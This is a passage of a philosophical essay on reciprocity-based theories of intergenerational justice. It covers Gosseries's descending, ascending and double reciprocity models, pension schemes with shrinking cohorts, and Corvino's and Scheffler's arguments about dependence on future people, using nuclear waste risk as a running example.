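A first generation received nothing from predecessors, so it has no duties under the justificatory maxim. Gosseries notes that the model cannot explain what would be wrong if such a generation squandered much of the capital available to it. This hardly matters as a point about prehistory, since nobody now has to decide what the first human beings owed.

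But Gosseries adds that one can view each generation as a first generation with regard to the goods it invented or discovered. In the English text, he concludes that the difficulty is therefore "devoid of practical implications", and the revised Spanish version, *Teorías de la justicia intergeneracional* (Gosseries, 2015), has equivalent wording. The argument seems to support the opposite conclusion, and the sentence may be missing a "not". If every generation is first with regard to its own inventions, the gap in the model reappears whenever anybody invents something.

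Suppose a generation inherits a basket worth 100 that contains no antibiotics. It discovers them, then uses them so carelessly that within sixty years bacteria are resistant to every one. It leaves a basket worth 100, with no working antibiotics. According to the substantive maxim, it has fully met its obligation. Yet its grandchildren, dying of infections that their grandparents could cure, surely have a complaint, and that complaint does not depend on what anyone gave their grandparents.

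One reply is that inventors build on what they inherit. The people who discovered antibiotics had inherited microscopes, laboratories and a good deal of biology, so perhaps they owed part of the discovery to their predecessors. This helps the defender only if the inheritance is valued by what it later made possible. The original basket might then be worth 130, because it included the biology that led to antibiotics, and a generation that left only 100 would have fallen short.

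How much the reactors' builders owe also depends on the date at which we value their inheritance. Uranium ore had few uses before physicists discovered nuclear fission. If we value the ore as people did when the builders' generation inherited it, the builders could use up the best deposits and owe almost nothing for them, but they owe a great deal if we value it by its later uses. Gosseries does not specify a date when he states the maxim. Oddly, valuing an inheritance in hindsight would mean that an inventive generation owes more than an idle one that started with the same things.

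Gosseries discusses an alternative theory from Léon Bourgeois, a French statesman whose doctrine of solidarism based public duties on social debt. In Gosseries's reconstruction, the first generation owned what it had and was entitled to waste it. Some later generations then left their inheritance to everyone who would come after, and the earth gradually became the common property of all generations. The living may not reduce what they inherited, because it belongs to their successors as much as to them. The theory forbids the same conduct as the descending model, but on the ground that the property was never only theirs. It also removes the puzzle about the first generation by conceding that it did nothing wrong. The theory gives weaker support for a duty to pass on inventions, because by the same reasoning the discoverers of antibiotics would own their discovery until they or someone after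 them chose to leave it to everyone.

The descending model therefore treats the benefits and harms of a new technology differently. Reciprocity does not require the inventors to pass on the benefits, though something else might. But if a new pesticide poisons soil that the inventors inherited, it shrinks the basket, and the pesticide's novelty is no excuse. Because the maxim counts only the total, however, the inventors may offset the damage with benefits they did not owe. If the pesticide ruins soil worth 15 but its development leaves behind chemical knowledge worth 20, the next generation receives 105, and the maxim is satisfied. The same reasoning would apply to nuclear fission or artificial intelligence.

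Counting an invention as repayment for what earlier generations gave assumes that the inventors can tell what it will be worth to later people. The philosopher Lawrence Becker holds that reciprocity requires people to pass on genuine goods, and that people without a clear idea of what will be good for future generations will not know how to act. They are likely to be least sure about an invention with no history of use, because they do not know its value.

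### Fritsch's asymmetrical reciprocity

Gosseries has a more general doubt, which would remain even if every problem about time were solved. A person born with multiple disabilities may give society less than she receives from it. Most people believe that justice still requires decent support for her, regardless of what she can give back. If reciprocity fails here, Gosseries asks, why should it be central to justice between generations? A defender can answer that reciprocity is only one of several sources of duties. But then the duty to give her more than she can return must come from another source, presumably concern for the person herself.

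The philosopher Matthias Fritsch tries to combine that concern with reciprocity. In *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice*, he argues that a return made to a third party is not a bargain with that person and leaves room for an interest in their well-being. He calls this combination asymmetrical reciprocity.

Thompson explains why the asymmetry matters. For Fritsch, the gifts of earlier generations include language, culture and political institutions, which not only benefit the people who receive them but become part of who they are. Nobody could repay such a gift with something of equal worth. The living can respond only by giving to those who come later.

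This answers Barry better than the train ticket does. A person can eat a toffee apple and remain exactly who she was, but she could not even object to her inheritance without a language that other people handed down to her. This answer also gives a reason why the obligation is owed to later generations, which the lunch example lacked, because people could never fully return what they received to those who gave it. And it removes the fixed amount, so no generation can claim that it has left 100 and owes nothing more.

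Thompson thinks that many people already reason this way. In the Gettysburg Address, Abraham Lincoln implied that the living could never repay the soldiers who had died, and that the right response was to preserve democratic government for later generations. Elders of the Yarralin community in northern Australia describe living people as the "behind mob", who always have to catch up with their forebears and try to do so by maintaining the Law for those who follow. These examples suggest that an appeal to past sacrifice can move people to act for the future, which is a practical advantage over more abstract theories, although they do not prove that the duty exists.

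Thompson also objects that some inheritances are "poisoned chalices", such as a ruined environment left by people who took no interest in their successors. Fritsch could answer that some good always comes with the bad, since even careless ancestors pass on a language. But if they did not mean to give anyone anything, the problem of unintended inheritance returns.

It is also unclear what the gifts contribute once Fritsch has added concern for later people. If that concern already gives the living a reason to act, they would have that reason even if no one had given them anything. Gentile and Sacconi report that David Heyd draws a similar conclusion, giving up reciprocity as the basis of duties to the future and appealing instead to a weaker ideal of solidarity with future people.

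If a first generation, which received nothing, must still look after its successors, then concern is enough to create the duty and the gift is unnecessary. If it has no such duty, Fritsch has not answered the first-generation objection. Perhaps the best defence is that concern creates some kind of duty, while the gift explains why a generation that has received so much would be unjust, and not only unkind, to leave nothing. Reciprocity would then still have a role, although a smaller one than Gosseries's maxims give it.

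In Fritsch's second model, generations take turns with the earth. As Thompson describes it, the earth does not divide into shares, and people cannot sacrifice one part of it and substitute another. A generation's duties do not depend on whether its predecessors did their part. This model handles new technologies much better than the descending model, because under it chemical knowledge could not make up for poisoned soil. But it does so by giving up the idea that what a generation received determines what it owes.

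### Counting risks among the things received

Gosseries's maxims concern capital, not danger, so applying them to risk extends the published theory. The natural extension is to count the risks that earlier people took, spared or created as part of what a generation received. Rio comes close to this when discussing Bourgeois in *Coopération entre les générations et environnement commun*. On the solidarist view, the living are indebted to earlier generations for the efforts that built their society, but Rio adds that those generations also caused some of today's difficulties, such as a degraded environment and scarce oil.

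Sometimes later people benefit from risks that earlier people chose to take, as when volunteers joined the first trials of a vaccine. The justificatory maxim, extended in this way, would give those who benefit a reason to bear some risk for people after them, perhaps by volunteering for new trials. It would not give them a reason to expose anyone else, because they benefited from other people's willingness to accept danger, and forcing danger on their successors would not pass that willingness on.

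In other cases earlier people spared later ones a risk. Suppose a town in 1900 spent 5 percent of a year's income on disposing of its arsenic safely, when dumping it beside the wells would have given each later resident a 1 in 1,000 chance of fatal poisoning. The residents of 1950 grew up with clean water as a result. If they dump their own arsenic to save the same share of their income, they are free riders in Gosseries's sense, because they have benefited from one precaution and refuse to pay for the next. The substantive maxim would require them to leave the water at least as safe as they found it. The model is most convincing here, because the earlier sacrifice was real and deliberate, and what the later residents owe is of the same kind.

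If the town had dumped the arsenic in 1900, the residents of 1950 would have inherited a danger, with no earlier sacrifice to exploit. The free-rider reading would then give them no duty to keep arsenic out of the wells. They could still have other duties to the people who drink the water, so it would not follow that they were permitted to dump more.

The reactors fit the extended model less well than the arsenic does. Earlier people left the builders no reactor waste, but they had no reactors and so gave nothing up. The builders therefore had no restraint to exploit. The first-generation objection applies to risks as it does to inventions, because the generation that creates a new kind of danger is the first that could have spared anyone from it.

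A defender could reply by counting safety as a whole. The builders grew up with sewers, vaccines and building codes, so they should pass on as much protection as they received. By that count, they could bury the waste if they removed an equal danger elsewhere, for example by closing coal plants whose smoke was killing people in the cities. The total danger would be no greater, but this sums risks across different people, which Hansson rejects. The villagers near the store would bear the new danger, while people in distant cities would get the cleaner air.

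## Repayment by successors and repayment to parents

Under descending reciprocity, what a generation owes its successors depends on what it inherited. Two other models start from the support that younger people give older ones. One is ascending reciprocity, as in pay-as-you-go pensions, where workers' contributions pay for current pensions instead of being saved for the workers' own old age.

*Ageing as Equals*, Sá Valente's thesis on justice in retirement pensions, sets out the model's two maxims. The justificatory maxim is that people owe something to their parents because of what their parents did for the grandparents. The substantive maxim is that they owe at least as much as their parents gave the grandparents. *Are We Measuring What Matters?* (Sá Valente and Gosseries, 2023) cites a similar argument in a 1983 parliamentary statement, that workers could build up "a moral claim on future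 pension entitlements" by supporting the elderly of their own day. *Family Transfers Involving Three Generations* (Arrondel and Masson, 2001) reports some evidence from French data that people help their parents expecting comparable help from their own children.

An expectation does not by itself create a duty, however. Suppose Ruth paid for her father's pension all her working life, and her son now wants to end the scheme. None of Ruth's contributions went to him, so it is unclear why they should oblige him to keep it going. In *The Practice-Independence of Intergenerational Justice*, Reglitz (2016) finds it difficult to see what would be wrong with stopping, as long as the old keep a guaranteed minimum while the scheme winds down. The free-rider argument, which gave the descending model some support, does not help Ruth much, because her son doesn't exploit anybody's contributions if he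 takes no pension himself. Her better complaint is that the law promised her a pension and she planned her life around it. That may well be a strong complaint, but it rests on the promise and would be just as strong if the government had spent her contributions on roads instead of her father's pension.

### Repaying the cost of childhood

In double reciprocity, each generation owes the people who raised it at least as much as it received from them. Sá Valente cites David Cosandey for this principle. In *The Self-Imposed Failure of Retirement Systems*, Cosandey argues that pension systems caused the fall in births that now weakens them. The systems pay people the same whether or not they raise children, although he considers raising children the main contribution anyone makes to a future pension. Birth rates may have fallen for many other reasons, but the moral principle doesn't depend on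 his explanation. The French economist Bichot makes the underlying economic point without relying on Cosandey's account of birth rates. Contributions are spent on today's retirees and not saved for the people who pay them, so future pensions depend on somebody raising future workers.

Sá Valente and Gosseries class this kind of support as direct reciprocity, because the parents receive something back from the same people they gave to. The model is "double" because each generation has two such exchanges, one with its parents and one with its children. This removes the puzzle about Ruth's son, who did receive something from her. But the toffee apple objection applies again, since no child asks for an upbringing. It is also odd to ask children to repay a decent upbringing, which their parents owed them.

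### When cohorts shrink

Suppose cohort A has 100 members, cohort B has 80 and cohort C has 50. Over a working life, each worker pays 10 towards the pensions of the previous cohort. When A retires, B pays in 800, so each member of A gets 8. When B retires, C pays in 500, so each member of B gets 6.25 after paying 10. The example is exaggerated, but the trend is realistic. According to Population Europe, a network of demographic research centres, Europeans over 65 will outnumber those aged 20 to 40 by 2038.

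On the ascending model, B has a valid complaint. Its members paid 10 each and can claim 10 each, so the 50 members of C must pay 16 each. The total stays at 800, so if cohort D has only 32 members, each must pay 25 to repay C.

The same figures may be fair on the double model. Suppose it costs 10 to raise a child. Each member of B received 10 in childhood and repaid 10 to A. B then raised only 50 children, at a total cost of 500, or 6.25 for each member of B, and C repays that amount. Each member of B therefore gets back 3.75 less than they repaid to A, which is the amount they saved by having fewer children.

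Gosseries tests all three models of reciprocity against changes in population size. Under the double model, a generation with many children may claim larger transfers in old age. If B raised 160 children, it would spend 20 per member and could claim the same amount back, twice what it paid to A. Each child would still repay only the cost of one upbringing, though it may seem strange that people can enlarge their pensions by having bigger families.

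The descending model has to specify whether the inherited basket must keep its total value or its value per person. Suppose the 80 members of B inherit a basket worth 800, or 10 each. If they pass on all of it and C has 50 members, each member of C gets 16. It would seem at least as fair to spend some of the surplus on the poorest members of B. If C has 160 members, the same basket provides only 5 each, and B would have to double its value to keep everyone at 10.

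| Model | If 50 people follow B | If 160 people follow B |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending: members of B get back the 10 they paid | Each successor pays 16 | Each successor pays 5 |
| Double: each successor repays an upbringing that cost 10 | Each member of B gets 6.25 | Each member of B gets 20 |
| Descending: the basket keeps its total value | Each successor inherits 16 | Each successor inherits 5 |
| Descending: the basket keeps its value per person | B must leave 500 | B must leave 1,600 |

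Reglitz argues that population decline is a problem for the ascending model, especially Joseph Heath's version, in which self-interest keeps people contributing. As cohorts shrink, workers carry a growing burden and can expect to gain less from the scheme. In the example, the members of B would have done better to keep their money in a box. Workers in this position are more likely to look for another way to provide for old age. Reglitz mentions Germany and Japan as countries where forecasters expect this pattern.

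Rising wages could partly resolve this objection. Sá Valente reports the economist Paul Samuelson's result that the real return on a pay-as-you-go pension equals workforce growth plus productivity growth. If C's contributions per worker were 60 percent higher than B's, C would pay in 800 and each member of B would get 10 back. That would take wage growth of about 1.6 percent a year over thirty years. Reglitz's objection is strongest where wages grow more slowly than this, or where private savings earn much more. It also concerns whether people will keep paying rather than whether they should. But the ascending model has a moral problem here too, because it can treat B fairly only by charging each member of C 16.

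A different difficulty for the double model is that real pension schemes also pay people who raised no children. Suppose 50 members of B each bear the full cost of one child, and the other 30 have none. With a flat pension of 6.25, the parents get back less than the 10 they spent, and the others get 6.25 without having spent anything. Damon (2008) reviews a proposal by the economists Alessandro Cigno and Martin Werding to correct this. They would keep a basic safety net and add two pensions, one based on past earnings and the other on how many children people raised and how much those children can contribute. France already does a little of this. It has paid pension supplements to parents of three or more children since 1945, and the head of its national pension fund told the Assemblée nationale that provisions linked to births account for about 20 billion euros of the main scheme's spending.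 But strict repayment would probably be unfair to childless people, since they also pay taxes for schools.

### Sá Valente's case for double reciprocity

Sá Valente calls a cohort a "first rider" if it receives more from the next cohort than it gave to the previous one, and a "last rider" if it receives less. Cohort B is a last rider. The ascending maxim forbids last riders but permits first riders, because people owe "at least" what their parents gave. A society therefore never has to start a pension scheme, but it may not end an existing one or let it shrink.

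He objects that this ignores how well off each generation is. Under the ascending maxim, a "peak generation" that is richer than both its parents and its children can demand as much from its poorer children as it gave to its parents. Today's French retirees may be close to such a generation. La Grande Conversation's *Les retraites et l'équité entre générations* (2024) reports official figures that put their standard of living 30 percent above their parents' in retirement, and 20 percent above what their children can expect. These figures cover retirement and not whole lives, but they make the case less hypothetical.

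An egalitarian might drop reciprocity and hold that children owe their parents support only if the parents are worse off through no fault of their own. Sá Valente finds this too unstable a basis for pensions, because it justifies them only while each generation is richer than the last. Suppose equality requires parents to make their children a net transfer of 1. They could give 10 and get 9 back, or give 1 and get nothing back. Both satisfy equality, so equality provides no reason to keep the pension scheme. The children could even borrow 9 to repay their parents, spread the debt over many later generations and end the scheme.

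His solution is a broad form of double reciprocity, which counts everything parents hand on, such as a safe environment, useful technology and the prospect of a long life. If parents inherited a world worth 100 units and leave one worth 90, then at 10 euros a unit they owe their own parents 1,000 euros but can claim only 900 from their children. A generation that leaves a worse world gets a smaller pension, so the scheme responds to inequality. It is also stable, because children whose lives are worth living always receive something of value and so owe something in return.

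Gosseries had objected that such broad accounting would require each generation to hand back the fruits of all past effort, and of nature as well. Sá Valente replies that people can choose a rate for converting units into money that keeps the debt reasonable. But if the rate is a matter of choice, workers could set it at one cent a unit, pay their parents 90 cents and still satisfy the maxim. The pension scheme would still exist, but it would pay almost nothing. His argument gives a reason why the parents' claim should be a tenth lower than the grandparents' was, but it does not establish how large either claim should be.

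### Whole lives instead of age groups

Gentile and Sacconi describe Gosseries's 2026 proposal to give up the idea of reciprocity between age groups, such as workers and the retired, and compare birth cohorts over whole lives. Because everyone ages, an apparent exchange between age groups is an exchange among the same people at different stages of life. Gosseries also points out that reciprocity theories tend to assume steady population growth, which hides the unequal terms that large and small cohorts may get.

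In the pension example, a survey comparing age groups in the year B draws its pension would find workers paying 10 each and retired people living on the proceeds. The scheme would seem to favour the old, although these retired people get back less than they paid in. Policy makers nevertheless often compare age groups. In its 2026 strategy on fairness between generations, the European Commission aims to share benefits and responsibilities "fairly across age groups". *An Index of Intergenerational Justice*, which covers a broad sample of European countries, also compares age groups instead of cohorts. One reason, according to Sá Valente and Gosseries, is that comparing whole lives requires past records for the old and forecasts for the young.

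A whole-life comparison can allow unequal returns on contributions. Sá Valente and Gosseries argue that a younger cohort may fairly pay more for health care than it gets back if its members live longer and in better conditions. Gentile and Sacconi report that the philosopher Elisabetta Galeotti thinks unstable populations make this kind of reciprocity unworkable. She would instead guarantee everyone enough at each stage of life, with more generous support for the young because early deprivation does lasting damage. One advantage of her view is that it would help a woman who cannot heat her home at 80, even if her cohort did well over its lifetime.

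For risks, however, the whole-life comparison shows an inequality between young and old that a comparison of a single year misses. Suppose everyone who lives near the waste store has a yearly 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from a leak. A 70-year-old with ten years left faces a total risk of 1 in 10,000, while a newborn with eighty years ahead faces 8 in 10,000. If the newborn is born just as the reactors close, she also gets none of the cheap electricity.

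### Duties to parents and risks to children

Ascending reciprocity cannot limit such a risk, because it concerns what people owe to earlier generations, and a long-lasting hazard affects later ones. The reactors' builders fulfil the maxim by paying their parents' pensions, however badly they store the waste. Careless storage could even increase the pensions they can claim. If a shallower store saved each builder 2, and the builders used the money to raise their parents' pensions from 10 to 12, they could later claim 12 from their own children, who would also inherit the waste.

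The model could at most limit the risks that younger people impose on older ones. A working generation might, for example, let inflation destroy the savings of the retired, or leave care homes short of staff in an epidemic. If the maxim were extended from money to risk, retired people who had protected their own parents from such dangers would have a claim to similar protection. This may matter a good deal to a care home resident, but it would not protect anyone living in the year 300.

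Double reciprocity is more promising, because what children owe depends on what their parents left them. Sá Valente concludes that parents have a selfish reason to leave the best world they can, since their pensions depend on it. But under his model, parents may leave a worse world if they accept a smaller pension. Builders who are content with a pension of 900 euros, for example, may leave a world worth 90. He says explicitly that the model does not settle how much parents should pass on.

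A fall in the builders' pensions also benefits the wrong people, because the workers who pay those pensions keep the difference and the villagers of the year 300 get nothing. Nor does the fall reflect the full danger. An index of the prospects of a child born when the store opens would leave out about five-sixths of the store's danger over five hundred years, because that share comes after the child's lifetime.

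A shrinking population makes this worse. Suppose guarding the store costs 400 a year. Eighty workers would pay 5 each, but fifty would pay 8. A leak would then probably harm fewer people, but the danger to each person living nearby would be no smaller.

### How far dependence on the young protects them

Even if the builders accept no duty, they might have a reason to be careful, because they will need younger people to pay their pensions and look after them. Suppose a builder is 40 when she chooses the store and expects to live to 85. Ten million workers will pay the pensions, and a thousand of them live near the store. If a leak left all thousand unable to contribute, her pension, worth 200,000 euros over her retirement, would fall by 20 euros. The chance of a leak in those 45 years is about 0.45 percent, so her expected loss is 9 cents, and out of self-interest she would pay almost nothing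 for a safer store.

If an accident with the same probability would instead halve the number of workers, she could lose up to 100,000 euros. Her expected loss would be about 450 euros, so she would have reason to pay several hundred euros for prevention. Dependence on the young therefore gives some protection against widespread dangers that arrive early, but it gives very little to a small group such as the villagers.

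Younger people could act before any leak by threatening to cut pensions if the builders choose the shallow store. A thousand villagers could not carry out this threat alone, but the rest of their cohort could do it for them. But a cut would also hurt retired people who had opposed the reactors, and workers who cut their parents' pensions might find their own children less willing to pay for theirs.

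Even a credible threat protects only the people who can make it. The builders could offer to accept smaller pensions if their children agree to the shallow store, and both sides might be better off. Overlap between the generations would then have helped them reach an agreement whose whole burden would fall on later people who had no part in it.

Gosseries (2011), in *A Justiça Intergeracional e A Metáfora do Refúgio de Montanha*, points out that overlap joins only a few generations and that philosophers place too much hope in it. A villager born in the year 100 may live alongside her parents and children, but every builder will have died before she is old enough to vote.

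## Whether people not yet born already give something back

Retired people depend on workers who are already alive. *Intergenerational Justice and the Non‐reciprocity Problem* (McCormick, 2009) uses this dependence and the overlap between generations to dispute the claim that future people are powerless. But people alive in the year 300 cannot support the reactors' builders in retirement. If they give the builders anything, the builders must receive it before those people are born. Corvino looks for such a benefit in the economy, and the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler looks for it in the value of what people do with their lives.

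### Corvino's economic argument

In *Why we need future generations*, Corvino argues that Channel Tunnel passengers who had not been born when the work began helped to pay the workers' wages, because investors put up the money in the expectation that people would go on buying tickets for decades. The tunnel, which links Britain and France, cost £9.5 billion and employed more than 15,000 workers between 1988 and 1994. Private investors financed it, 80 percent through loans and 20 percent through shares, in return for the right to run it for 55 years, later extended to 99. The tunnel company, founded in 1986, paid its first dividend in 2009.

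He finds the same dependence in business and public finance. Companies pay for research because they hope to sell the results to later customers, and governments can borrow long-term because later taxpayers will take over the debt. If everyone learned that no more children would be born, much of this spending would stop, and people who live on wages would suffer first.

Corvino's argument runs roughly as follows:

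1. The living can make later people's lives better or worse.
2. The living are better off because they can reasonably expect successors who will carry on what they have begun.
3. Both sides therefore gain from cooperation.
4. The living therefore have a self-interested reason to leave their successors enough to continue the shared projects.
5. This reason lasts only while the cost to the living is no greater than what they gain from the expectation.

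He calls the level in step 4 "transgenerational sufficiency". This level is higher in societies that invest further ahead, so he thinks modern societies owe their successors more than ancient ones did.

Corvino extends the argument to people the living will never meet by imagining that astronomers discover the sun will explode in 2100. Someone born in 1990 will probably be dead by then, and has plenty of younger people to trade with in the meantime. But the workers of 2070, with thirty years left, would struggle to borrow and so have little reason to honour old debts. Someone considering buying a bond in 2040 would foresee this and invest less, so the absence of people in the twenty-second century would harm her, though only through the generations in between.

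The effect presumably weakens with distance in time. At an interest rate of 3 percent, an investor would pay only about £140 today for £1 million due in 300 years. News that the world would end in 300 years would therefore hardly change what a bank would lend the builders, though it might horrify them.

In *On synchronic direct intergenerational reciprocity*, Wiseman (2025) replies that Corvino has not found the relation that reciprocity theories require, whether those theories rest on self-interest or on fairness. He also argues that neither kind of theory would support transgenerational sufficiency, and he extends his criticism to every view that the unborn already benefit the living.

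The benefit in step 2 is odd, because the tunnel's investors needed only to believe that there would be passengers. If an undetected virus had been making everyone infertile in 1988, they would have lent the same money and the workers would have received the same wages, even though the unborn passengers they expected would never exist. Those wages are hard to describe as something the unborn gave. Corvino could reply that the expectation must be reasonable, but a reasonable expectation can still be false. The unborn also cannot withhold the benefit, and Corvino accepts that they cannot refuse whatever the living offer, so they are in a poor position to bargain.

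### Scheffler's infertility scenario

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks each member of his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent to this, even though they would not be alive to experience it. Part of their distress would be about the violent deaths of people they love. In a second case, the infertility scenario, nobody dies early but no more children are born. According to Timmerman's summary, Scheffler predicts that in both cases people would see less reason to look for a cure for cancer, make art or campaign for political causes, and might not even carry out everyday plans.

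Cancer research is Scheffler's clearest example because, if the future is short, researchers may never reach a cure that could be decades away, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people only briefly. He expects any project that may take decades, or whose benefits come mostly over the long term, to lose some of its appeal, including much work on social institutions and the environment.

In a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler describes this dependence as a kind of reciprocity. Later people depend on the living for the conditions of their lives, and the living depend on later people for confidence in the value of what they do. The Oxford philosopher Greaves, who reviewed the book, finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give much weight to the living's dependence on later people if it is a matter of self-interest. For Greaves, the reason to protect the happiness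 of quadrillions of people would then be that one feels better about one's own life while cycling to work.

Scheffler rejects the self-interested reading, saying that we have an interest in the survival of future people partly because they already matter to us. Greaves answers that the interest then adds no independent reason to care about them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base duties on the exchange, because if the living already care about later people, they have a reason to protect them even if they get nothing back. It is less damaging to Scheffler's own purpose, because in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2021) he presents such reasons as extra motivation that can work alongside moral concern.

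Corvino agrees that people would lose something of value in the infertility scenario, but doubts that this loss alone would make them give up their work. In his version, aliens release an undetectable virus that will make everyone infertile. They tell one cancer researcher and threaten to kill her if she makes it public within a year. Corvino divides her reasons for working into career, community and cause. She has lost the cause, since nobody will live to benefit from a cure. But she still has her salary, the pleasure of solving hard problems and other people's admiration, so he thinks she might well carry on.

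Once the news gets out, private investors withdraw because a cure would come too late to earn them anything, and voters want public money spent on people's present needs. Even if the researcher could pay for the work herself, others would now see it as a selfish hobby. Corvino thinks the researcher would then stop, and concludes that the living need future people mainly for economic reasons.

The case does not separate money from value as cleanly as he suggests. The researcher loses other people's admiration because they now think her work is pointless, as Scheffler predicted. Some of her funders may also have wanted to save lives, and they stop funding her for the same reason. While she kept the secret, people who still believed in the cause paid and admired her. She could live off everyone else's confidence in the future, but that is weak evidence that this confidence matters less than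 the money.

### A small chance of extinction

Both arguments depend on what people expect, and a small chance of extinction hardly changes those expectations. Scheffler says he knows that human life could end suddenly at any time, yet he normally takes it for granted that humanity will continue long after his death. If his work keeps its value for him despite this knowledge, it would presumably still do so if the danger rose slightly.

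Investors would react in much the same way. Suppose a new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each decade. A lender who would otherwise accept 3 percent a year would need about 3.01 percent to make up for the chance that nobody is left to repay the loan. Humanity would have a 99.5 percent chance of surviving a fifty-year tunnel project, so hardly anyone would cancel it. Yet among eight billion people, the expected number of deaths in the first decade is eight million. The living would have good reason to fear for their own lives, but that reason does not come from reciprocity with the unborn.

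If the chance of extinction were 10 percent a decade, the lender would need about 4.1 percent, and humanity would have only a 59 percent chance of surviving the fifty years. Long projects would be much harder to finance. So dependence on successors gives the living a reason to avoid extinction if people widely expect it or know it to be fairly likely, but very little reason to avoid a small chance of it.

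Greaves describes a utilitarian view with very different implications. If about 10 quadrillion people could live in the future, raising the chance of imminent extinction by one in ten million means a billion fewer lives in expectation, which on this view is roughly as bad as wiping out a tenth of the population throughout the next century. The same increase would make no noticeable difference to the lender. Someone who objects to adding up small risks across people, as Hansson does, may reject this comparison, but it would still be strange to conclude that a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone matters about as much as a hundredth of a percentage point on a loan.

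If the people who run the technology discover that it is more dangerous than the public believes and keep this secret, the danger would not affect the loan, and investment continues as before. In Corvino's own example, a researcher confides the secret to a historian, and the economy carries on normally until the historian tells the authorities. The self-interested argument therefore gives those who know about a danger a reason to conceal it as well as a reason to reduce it, and concealing it may cost less.

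### Harms short of collapse

Corvino requires the living to leave successors who are well enough off to continue the projects they inherit, so his argument might still limit lesser harms. He tests it on the choice between 1.5 and 2 degrees of global warming. According to the estimates he cites, average income per person in 2100 would be 5 percent lower at 2 degrees, and 10 to 20 percent lower in many tropical and subtropical countries. He concedes that justice as reciprocity would not forbid the extra half degree if the living saved more by allowing it than they lost through weaker expectations. He would regard that as a poor result for his theory.

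Corvino answers that nobody can know which projects the poorer successors would abandon, so the uncertainty would threaten all long-term investment. This seems too strong. If incomes grow by 1.5 percent a year for 75 years, they roughly triple, and a loss of 5 percent leaves people about 2.9 times as rich as today. Few lenders would doubt that such people could repay a loan. Corvino also cites a European Central Bank stress test in which the probability of default rises by 37 percent for companies highly exposed to climate disasters. But that scenario assumes no climate mitigation, so it is weak evidence about the effect of half a degree. *Climate Change and Justice between Nonoverlapping Generations* (2015) criticises indirect reciprocity as too undemanding, and Corvino's direct version seems open to the same complaint.

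The villagers near the waste store are in an even worse position. As with pensions, self-interest gives the builders almost no reason to protect so small a group, because after a leak the rest of the country could still carry on every project it inherited. Corvino defends climate mitigation by comparing its costs with the whole benefit of having successors, but the builders' reason to take a particular precaution depends on how much it adds to that benefit.

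Scheffler's argument may extend a little further. An engineer who hoped the reactors would help later people live good lives would have some reason to worry about the wells. But most of what gives her life value, such as friendships or contributions to science, could keep its value even if a distant village were poisoned.

### Interests that outlast a life

Later people might also benefit earlier ones who have died. Corvino gives the example of a film director who wanted critics to take her work seriously. She dies without recognition, and a few years later critics decide that her films are masterpieces. Many philosophers think her interest in this recognition did not end with her death. If they are right, the later critics have made her better off.

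Corvino sees two limits to this idea. Like the idea of duties to the dead, it will not persuade anyone who thinks that only experiences can make a life better or worse. And many people care little about what happens after they die, apart from how family and friends will remember them.

One advantage of posthumous interests as a basis for limiting risk is that they depend on what actually happens. If a hidden danger kills everyone, the director never gets her recognition, however confident she was of getting it. So she would have some reason to oppose even a small or secret chance of extinction, though a 1 in 1,000 chance would give her only a thousandth as much reason as certain extinction.

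The builders' interests in the future do less to protect the villagers. A builder who wants to be remembered as a public benefactor has a reason to prevent a leak, but he could also protect his reputation by destroying the records that connect him to the store. Another builder may care mainly about the future of his football club, which a leak would not harm.

### Reciprocity without an exchange

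In all these arguments, reciprocity requires later people to give something in return. Gentile and Sacconi call this comparative reciprocity because it compares what people contribute with what they receive. They also find in Rawls a noncomparative idea of reciprocity as mutual respect between free and equal citizens, which institutions satisfy by securing the conditions for political and social equality. Gosseries's example of a disabled woman who cannot give back as much as she receives is a problem for the comparative idea but not for the noncomparative one, since others owe her the same respect they owe any other citizen.

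Karnein's view of the generations as partners in one long project is closer to the comparative idea, because each generation has to contribute, although they do not trade benefits. For example, a sea wall might take four generations to build and protect nobody until it is finished. The first generation lays the foundations but is never protected by the wall. The fourth is protected, but it also finishes the work, without which the foundations would have been useless. Unlike the tunnel's passengers, the fourth generation has to exist and do its part, because merely expecting it to do so would not get the wall finished.

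On this view, a generation that secretly uses cheap concrete fails its partners even if the wall has only a 1 in 20 chance of collapsing and nobody ever finds out. This improves on Corvino's argument, but it covers only dangers that threaten the project. A leak into one village's water might not damage the wall or any other project the generations share.

It is also unclear how people who do not exist yet can be partners. *Reciprocity, Boundaries, and Regression* raises this objection to Alessandro Ferrara's related idea of "vertical reciprocity". The living can take on obligations to later people, but they cannot bind those people to reciprocate. The fourth generation never agreed to finish the wall and might prefer to move the town inland.

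Christie Hartley avoids this problem by starting from what citizens owe their contemporaries. As Gentile and Sacconi explain her 2026 paper, citizens of a liberal democracy share the project of building and sustaining a community of mutual respect. They see one another as having an "inviolability founded on justice", a standing that others may not sacrifice for a greater total benefit. They expect later people to inherit the project, and they recognise that those people will have the same standing. Citizens who damage the conditions that later people will need to continue the project are therefore unfaithful to their commitment to one another.

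Hartley's argument offers the villagers much more than the other arguments do. Each villager will have the same standing as each builder, so it does not matter that the economy could manage without the villagers. The duty does not depend on the builders' own expectations, so it holds even if the danger is small or secret. Hartley's view need not forbid every risk, because contemporaries who respect one another still put each other at risk by driving. But it would require the builders to take the villagers' exposure as seriously as a similar exposure among themselves.

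The argument is weakest where it moves from present citizens to future ones. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns (2025), in *Do we have relational reasons to care about intergenerational equality?*, argue that reasons for equality that arise from people's relationships do not extend to generations that never overlap. Hartley could reply that she is concerned with the conditions for respect, not with equal shares. But her argument still seems to rely largely on the claim that every person has a certain standing. If future people will have that standing, the builders have a reason not to poison them, whatever they owe their fellow citizens. Reciprocity adds a second reason, which is that careless builders also let down contemporaries who share their commitment and can object now. Since the commitment is between citizens, it is less clear how it would protect people in a village across the border.

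In an essay for E-IR, a website on international relations, Tiziana Andina argues that reciprocity is impossible between parties separated by time, and that the power of the living over later people makes the difficulty worse. Corvino uses Andina's earlier idea of transgenerational actions, which need more than one generation to complete, to argue nearly the opposite, that the unborn cooperate with the living. Andina (2026), in *Revisiting Ontology to Reshape Transgenerational Justice*, proposes replacing reciprocity with "vertical justice". She treats past, present and future people as members of one political community, the "transgenerational civitas".

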